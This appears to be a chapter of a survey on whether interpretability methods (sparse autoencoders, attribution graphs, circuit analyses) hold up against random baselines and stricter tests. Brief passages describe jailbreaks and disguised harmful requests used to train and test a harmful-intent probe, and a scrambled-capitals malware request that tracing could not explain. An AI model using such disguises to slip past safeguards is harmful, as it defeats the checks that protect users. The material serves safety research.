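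Some directions kept a stable meaning across datasets. The team took 915 common words and checked whether each became steadily more common or steadily rarer as a neuron's activation rose. This held in all four datasets for 1.9% of word-neuron pairs. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce that about once in 13 million pairs. Finding these pairs required several datasets and the full range of activations, and looking only at the top ten sentences would probably have missed most of them.

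These percentages may not apply to SAEs. In the blind scoring by Bricken and colleagues, SAE features scored far higher than neurons. But that comparison didn't include random directions, and neurons may score no higher than random directions do.

### Dead salmon and random networks

A *random control* is the same analysis run on a random or untrained object, to see whether the results look just as convincing. Adebayo and colleagues made the idea well known in interpretability in 2018 by showing that saliency maps could still look plausible after the network's weights were randomised.

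*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using such controls routinely. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs, but it had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests of pure noise yield about fifty false positives.

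Correcting for the number of tests gets rid of the salmon. It doesn't help when the random object contains real information, as a random neural network does. For such cases *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the analysis on the trained network and on *B* randomised copies, and computing

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

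The paper applies this test to linear probes. One set of probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern of numbers, so a probe can presumably learn the pattern for "awful". Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

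A third experiment tested a popular claim from Gurnee and Tegmark that language models contain a map of the world. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small open model, had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Before any layer had processed them, the model's stored representations of words already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through randomised layers lowered the figure to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference from the random copies was far too large to be chance. The result supports the claim that the model encodes location, but its layers added much less of that information than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

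A layer can fail such a test and still contain the information. In the film review experiment, results for the later layers were rising relative to those for the random copies, and a larger experiment might have shown a clear difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses. It also calls beating a randomised network a low bar.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have trouble beating even random controls on how well their feature labels score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had randomised in several ways. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to label them. They then gave the same model excerpts with some tokens marked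 and had it judge, from the label alone, whether the feature had fired on those tokens.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also included a version that received fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. Its score fell close to chance, which shows that the judge wasn't simply approving everything. The score therefore measures whether a feature follows a describable pattern in the text, and a random network contains many such patterns because its input does.

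The patterns in the trained and random models were of different kinds, though. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens a feature's strongest activations were spread over. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had noticed much the same by eye when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. A feature that fires on the word "however" can get an excellent label score without showing anything about what the model has learned.

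Two earlier comparisons were more favorable to SAEs. Label scores distinguished trained from random versions of that one-layer model, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may differ because useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, aren't necessarily rare in the data. Model size may explain the one-layer result, since Heap and colleagues found that random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed only as the models grew.

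*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* tested one family of models and one source of text, and it states explicitly that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. The paper has since been retitled to fault the scores, which fits the evidence. A high average label score for a gallery therefore can't replace checking what kind of features the SAE found.

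### Dictionaries with random parts

A researcher can also randomise the SAE and leave the model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a first experiment on artificial data. For that experiment, they generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They then tested whether four kinds of SAE could recover the features, each with a dictionary size that exactly matched the number of features.

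When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four methods explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a close relative, found only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance, so a dictionary can reconstruct the data well even when almost all of its features are wrong.

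Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be even harder, because real features tend to occur together and the features in their test were independent. But their test was probably too hard in another respect, because 20 features in 100 dimensions interfere with each other more than the 160 features in 2,304 dimensions that their SAEs used at a time on Gemma 2 2B. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for Gemma or Claude.

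Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so for Gemma the team compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The first kept the features' decoder directions fixed at random values throughout training. The second, called "soft-frozen", let the directions move, but only within a set angle of their random starting points. The third kept the encoder's weights fixed at random values, so training could change little about when features fired except by adjusting their thresholds.

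The table gives the results for BatchTopK at one layer. The detection column shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the feature most relevant to a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. The editing column measures whether editing features can change one fact without changing others, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language as French.

| Version | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
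|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their baselines as matching trained SAEs, at 0.69 against 0.72 for detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different random versions, because the summary takes the best one on each measure. This is a mild case of the selection that the paper warns about. No single random version matches the trained SAEs on every measure. Across three settings and several types of SAE, the trained ones did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing, even though each version had only three training runs.

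Some of the editing scores also look better than they are, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others. An edit that did nothing should therefore get about 0.5, and random directions scored only slightly higher, at 0.55. At a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so little can be concluded from a baseline matching it there.

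The soft-frozen version comes closest to the trained one, and it isn't very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far towards a true feature at right angles to it reaches a similarity of

$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$$

with that feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. There was plenty of room to learn. Its encoder was also free to learn when each feature should fire, and that largely determines how easy a feature is to label. It is no great surprise, then, that labels for its features were 88% accurate, against 90% for the trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features had labels more than 70% accurate.

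The detection result is the most damaging one for SAEs. A random encoder scored 0.64 and random directions scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck. This is the denominator problem again, since every feature in the dictionary is another chance to find a match. A researcher who claims that an SAE contains a feature for sentiment should therefore report how well the best feature in a random dictionary detects it. Korznikov and colleagues offer their randomized versions as a check for new kinds of SAE, and describe the paper as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method itself.

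### A probe for harmful requests

An SAE that beats a random dictionary may still not be worth training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on SAEs, tested whether they helped with a task that people cared about for other reasons. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

The task was to detect from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team added *jailbreaks*, texts designed to get a model past its safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous-looking text. A harmful request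 kept its label whether or not the jailbreak worked.

The important test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets than the 4,046 training examples. They included two jailbreaks absent from training and new disguises, such as a request to repeat a harmful-looking text in capitals. The team expected SAEs to do well here. A linear probe on all the activations, known as a *dense* probe, can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe limited to a few features should have less opportunity to do so, and if one of those features represented "harmful intent", the probe should keep working when the jailbreaks changed.

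Instead, the dense probe generalized better, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but was distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar kinds. Some of the SAEs had not been trained on the model's side of conversations, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap.

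The SAE failed to capture part of the missing information. When the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's AUC dropped by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. Testing on familiar prompts alone would have made the reconstruction look nearly perfect.

SAEs did help clean the data. Early on, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have separated the two sets without detecting harm. The team removed this and similar clues before the main experiment, so the dense probe benefited from a discovery made with an SAE. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the comparison against SAEs. They also doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, except by reading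 the data.

The experiment could not have shown an SAE to be meaningfully better than the dense probe, which scored 0.999. The team would still have found a score close to the probe's encouraging, but the SAEs did not achieve one.

Smith and colleagues announced that they would deprioritise fundamental SAE research for the time being and keep SAEs as one tool among others. Neel Nanda, one of the team, explained on social media that they based the decision on the probing experiment together with other evidence. SAEs had also failed at other tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and had scored poorly at steering on AxBench. Defects such as missing features kept turning up. Nanda thought the few successes seemed niche or contrived, and that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

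Sam Marks, who had worked on using SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier, objected to part of the reasoning. He argued that even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield probes that work better on unfamiliar data. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and a negative answer counts against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. A fairer test would let a person read the features and remove the irrelevant ones.

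This seems right about the theory, and Smith and colleagues had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win. The point is less helpful to someone deciding what to work on. Nanda replied that if SAEs are justified on practical grounds, they ought to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Marks also conceded that deleting gendered words had turned out to work well in the gender bias task, so the task was easier than it had appeared and the SAE's success less impressive.

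### Early successes and stronger baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues, who included two members of the DeepMind team, asked the same question on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to spotting happy tweets. They simulated a practitioner who trains five standard kinds of probe and uses whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the final test score improved. As in AxBench, using separate data for choosing and testing guards against luck.

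With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score went down slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues thought that SAEs might do better under difficult conditions, so they tested them with as few as two training examples, with imbalanced classes and with wrong labels. SAEs did not improve the average score in any of these conditions. On eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, such as the French living rooms, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

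They also ran a test similar to Marks's fairer one. For three of those eight datasets, they had one language model describe the eight most relevant features and another rank them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 in one case and 0.052 in another, but this recovered only a small part of what the probe had lost on the unfamiliar data. A feature can have a relevant label and still be the wrong one to rely on, as the living room feature was.

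These results seemed to conflict with a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, in which SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. The Anthropic probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baseline 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%, but the baseline still used only the last token. Once they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to use, SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time, so more than half of their apparent wins had come from giving them the whole prompt and the baseline a single token.

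The same thing happened with data cleaning. In one dataset, the task was to tell human writing from text by ChatGPT. An SAE feature did fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. This worked because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. On its own, this result could have been presented as evidence for the value of SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation.

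A single SAE feature for ungrammatical text led researchers to suspect that many labels were wrong in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with 25% of the labels. Ordinary logistic regression could also find such errors. The SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than the ordinary probe, which had learned some of the wrong labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse where the original labels were right.

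Kantamneni and colleagues describe probing as a proxy for usefulness and don't rule out that SAEs help elsewhere. All 113 datasets use concepts that somebody has already named and labelled, which suits ordinary probes. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for has no labels to train on. Even with labels, an ordinary probe provides one direction to interpret, while an SAE can break down the difference between two groups of texts into several features that a person can inspect one by one. Any claim that those features lead to discoveries simpler methods would miss also needs to be tested against a baseline, because a simpler method found the same faults in the two cleaning examples.

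## Circuit diagrams and the prompts left out of them

Researchers who publish a circuit diagram claim more than those who publish a feature gallery. They claim that the model has certain features and also that it got from a prompt to its answer through the steps in the diagram. They may mean that the model took these steps on one particular prompt, or that it generally does this kind of task that way. One good experiment can establish the claim about a single prompt, but the general claim needs tests on many prompts, including some that the researchers didn't pick.

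### From a prompt to a diagram

The best-known diagrams come from two papers that Anthropic published on the same day in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

The researchers first choose a behaviour and a prompt that brings it out. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, they trace the steps in a stand-in for the model, built with a *cross-layer transcoder*. This relative of the SAE learns to predict the outputs of the model's neurons using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

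The best stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts, from which the team had excluded the easiest. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the stand-in by adding an error term wherever it differs from the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. The corrected version exactly matches the original's output on that prompt, though it may still get there by different steps.

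The attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a_s* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. They have to decide how much to keep. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model completes an acronym:

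| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error terms and pruned nodes. The smallest graph has almost nine tenths fewer nodes than the largest, and its completeness score is a third lower.

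Since 55 nodes are still too many for a readable figure, the researchers group them by hand into "supernodes" and name each group. In another acronym example, they combine three features that respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. They also deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because these often omit necessary but boring features, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about maths. The completeness scores in the table therefore don't apply to the simplified diagrams, which are the ones most readers remember.

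Others have since tried to automate the grouping. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features by how they respond to targeted prompts. On two circuits about capitals, its subgraphs averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, a stricter score that gives less credit for partial explanations. Reporting such scores for the simplified graph is an improvement, but two circuits on a favourite topic of the field are little evidence of how well the method works elsewhere.

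### How Claude 3.5 Haiku came to write "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected to find improvisation, in which the model writes the line word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. They computed the graph for the word "rabbit" and found something else:

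1. At the word "it", features for the sound of the ending became active.
2. At the newline token, before the second line had begun, these features activated others for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Just before the last word, the "rabbit" features activated features that make the model say "rabbit".

The graph describes the stand-in model, so the team tested the idea on the real one. Intervening at one token at a time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline, several words before the model had to produce the rhyme. If the model had been improvising, there would have been no reason for that position to matter.

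The features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them made the model write a transition that suited "habit" instead. When the team injected "green" after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This is strong evidence that the model planned when given these prompts. The team had settled the labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, and an effect confined to the newline would be unlikely to occur by chance.

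It is harder to say how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, presumably 35 of 50. That figure may depend on what counts as the injected word, since one of the "rabbit" lines the paper prints as a success ends in "hare". It also measures how well a plan works when someone else supplies it. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, which is a better guide to how often the model makes its own plans. For the other half, they don't know whether the model wasn't planning or their transcoder had no features for the planned words.

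### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about having selected their examples. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published examples success cases, existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

The estimate is useful because it puts a limit on how much searching the published examples required. If a quarter of prompts succeed, someone who tries ten has a 94% chance of at least one success, so readers needn't suspect that each diagram was picked from thousands of attempts. But the team didn't report how many prompts they tried or define "satisfying", and they chose the prompts themselves. People who know what their tool can't detect will tend to try prompts that suit it, so the success rate on random prompts could well be lower.

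Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model correctly continued with "Sally". The graph connected the earlier "Sally" to the answer but didn't show why the model looked back at that word, because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. The new method did worse here than older ones, which had already explained this behaviour in simpler models. It had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where it didn't show how the model identified the correct answer.

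In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with erratic capitals and scrambled words, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This gap is awkward because someone checking a model for safety would be especially interested in such strange prompts.

The team also found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples when they checked the features for adding two-digit numbers against all 10,000 possible problems. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They ask how much worse such errors must be for features related to refusal, where no complete list of cases exists.

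The interventions also leave some room for choice. The team usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several layers, and used the layer where the effect was largest. Across many pairs of features, one feature's influence on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. That correlation is good but leaves many exceptions, and predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

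An addition experiment by Ameisen and colleagues shows how a single intervention can make an explanation look better supported than it is. The model was computing 36 + 59. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added the 9 to itself. If that were the explanation, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The team reports both results and warns against reading much into the first, which would have been very persuasive on its own.

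Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies by arguing that qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method's value, just as a microscope's value lies in what it helps people discover. This seems right when the aim is discovery. The graph led the team to an explanation they hadn't expected, which other researchers could then test with other tools.

The comparison works less well for safety audits, where a user also needs to know what it means to find nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism. If the method would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability only to

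$$\frac{0.1\times0.75}{0.1\times0.75+0.9}\approx 7.7\%$$

Lindsey and colleagues also conclude, without the arithmetic, that failing to find a problem would be only a very modest reason to think a model is safe.

### Other models and other poems

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the "rabbit" experiment in full, because the model and the transcoder are proprietary. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced the release of software for making attribution graphs of popular open models. Several groups have since looked for planning in such models, using attribution graphs or other methods.

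In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish *forward planning*, where a representation of a future word causes the model to produce it later, from *backward planning*, where the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to it. The "rabbit" example from the work on Haiku, which Ameisen helped lead, was an example of both.

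Their simplest task required planning one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model reliably got such cases right, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the upcoming noun made correct uses of "an" less common, so the models were using these features.

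The results for couplets were different. Hanna and Ameisen had a larger model generate 985 first lines on 43 topics and asked each Qwen model to complete them. The largest Qwen model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified the features from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

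To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this steering, and had the steered model finish both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often either way, so the steered lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the originals. The attribution graphs suggest this is because the model begins the second line with little planning, and near the end retrieves the sound it needs from the first line. That is closer to the improvisation Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model did have features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night".

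Other studies also found that planning increases with model size. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning even in the smallest models it tested, and more in models that were larger or trained to follow instructions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word before the model had written the line. In Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the advantage of probing at the newline rather than at the first word of the new line grew with model size. Hanna and Ameisen point out, though, that successful prediction by a probe doesn't establish planning, since a probe can also predict the future output of a model that merely writes 0, 2, 4, 6.

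*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the most direct attempt to repeat the intervention, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, steering towards a new rhyme worked at only one position, but in all 247 test cases with a detectable effect, that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word. Steering at the newline had no effect. In most trials, randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect at the last token, though that effect was much weaker. A sharp peak at one position is therefore not evidence of planning by itself. The peak in Haiku was informative because it came so long before the rhyme.

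Jacopin also steered at the newline while the models wrote the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word came out as the first word 703 times, and the rhyme stayed the same. These tests could miss features for a plan, because Jacopin had picked features by the words they promote. The last experiment therefore did not use the transcoder, and instead copied the model's entire internal state at the newline from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying.

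Jacopin calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation, which seems fair because the models are much smaller than Haiku. The finding about Haiku still holds for the couplets the team tested. But the claim that "language models plan their rhymes" is too broad, since the results for small models are mixed and even a model with 14 billion parameters seldom writes a line towards a word chosen in advance.

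### Twenty-six attention heads and one kind of sentence

Some earlier researchers defined their circuits over a whole class of prompts from the start. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied example, the *indirect-object circuit* in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues chose this task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the model rated the right name as more likely than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

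Their circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this information to turn the attention of later heads away from "John". Those later heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains backup heads, which copy the name only when a researcher disables the usual ones, and heads that make the right answer less likely.

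Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit can do the task as well as the whole model.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains all the components that the model uses for the task.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no components that are irrelevant to the task.

The backup heads show why faithfulness isn't enough. A circuit without them could do the task well. But if someone disabled the usual copying heads, the model could still produce "Mary", whereas the circuit would fail. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed their hardest tests.

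To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to *ablate* the rest of the model, which means replacing its activations with uninformative ones. Wang and colleagues used average activations from sentences with three unrelated names. These preserve the grammar but not the information about which name is repeated. They then compared the lead of "Mary" over "John" in the model's raw scores:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{average lead in the circuit}}{\text{average lead in the full model}}\times100\%$$

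Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score depends heavily on the details of the test. When they ablated the connections between heads instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, even though Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of connections. Ablating at every token lowered the score, and using more sentences to calculate the average activations raised it.

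The score also depends on whether the averaging comes first. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit also resembled the model on average but differed widely on individual sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

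Some of these differences arise because the ablations test circuits on different tasks. Replacing activations with zeros removes even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to work that out as well as choose the name. Replacing them with averages keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers who use different ablations may correctly arrive at different circuits. Researchers therefore need to state which task their circuit is meant to perform.

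In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict tests to six published circuits. The equivalence test requires that the circuit and the full model be equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. The independence test requires that, once the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining model be unrelated to those of the full model. The minimality test requires that every connection in the circuit matter more than a randomly added one usually does.

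| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into models by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in a Python description | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only two circuits from trained models passed any of the tests, and both came from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little loss of faithfulness.

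A circuit could capture most of a mechanism and still fail all three of these demanding tests. On an easier test, the indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Wang and colleagues had therefore clearly found something real, though not the complete and minimal account that a diagram can suggest.

A component's name can also suggest a more general role than the component has. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in another small model that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" in a circuit for the same task. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. It may do so more consistently on sentences about Mary and John, but then its name describes only its role in those sentences.

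### When an intervention creates its own route

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a subtler way that interventions can mislead. It can occur in *subspace patching*, where a researcher copies activations from one prompt to another, but only the part that lies along a chosen direction.

Suppose a model holds two numbers. The first is 1 if the right answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John", but no later part of the model uses it. The second controls the answer but is 0 on all ordinary prompts, because the model normally chooses the name by another route. A researcher takes the activations for a "John" prompt, (−1, 0), and replaces the part along the diagonal direction with the corresponding part from a "Mary" prompt, (1, 0). The result is

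$$(-1,0)+\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model answers "Mary". The patch took information from a number that the model ignores and used it to switch on a route that is normally inactive, so a researcher who concluded that the model uses the diagonal direction to choose names would be wrong. An algorithm that searches for the direction with the largest effect may well find combinations like this. Makelov and colleagues reported examples in real language models, including on the indirect-object task.

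Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad. A genuine representation is usually spread over many dimensions, some of which may have no effect on later layers, so even a sensible explanation can meet the definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. However common the problem is, the example with two numbers shows that a successful patch isn't enough. A researcher should also check whether the part that changes the answer varies on ordinary prompts. This is less of a worry for the "rabbit" features, because they were already active at the newline before anyone intervened, but some doubt remains because the team pushed them below zero, which never happens in normal use.

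More than one circuit can also pass every test. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One such function is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the answers would be the same. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and that different algorithms could match the same network under interventions.

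Nobody can search a large language model this thoroughly, so it is unclear how many rival explanations a typical published circuit has. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers to familiar prompts may not care, because any of the explanations will do. But the explanations might predict different answers to an unfamiliar prompt, and a safety auditor would need to know which one was right. The auditor could test a prompt or an intervention on which the predictions differ, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they steered the model at the newline to distinguish planning from improvisation.

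## Experiments on how people judge explanations and examples

An auditor can test a diagram on a new prompt to see whether it fits the model, but this doesn't show whether the diagram helps readers. They may learn nothing from an accurate explanation, or feel well informed after reading a wrong one. Experimenters therefore measure understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do, with and without an explanation, and counting the correct predictions.

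### Predicting what activates part of a network

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested feature visualisations, the synthetic pictures that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had popularised. In their first experiment, ten people looked at pictures that strongly or weakly activated one *feature map*, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. They then picked which of two new photographs activated the feature map strongly.

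Participants picked correctly 82% of the time with the synthetic pictures and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that activated the same feature map, included only as a baseline. With the photographs, they were also surer of their correct answers and about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people gave a similar result, and those already familiar with such neural networks did no better than the others.

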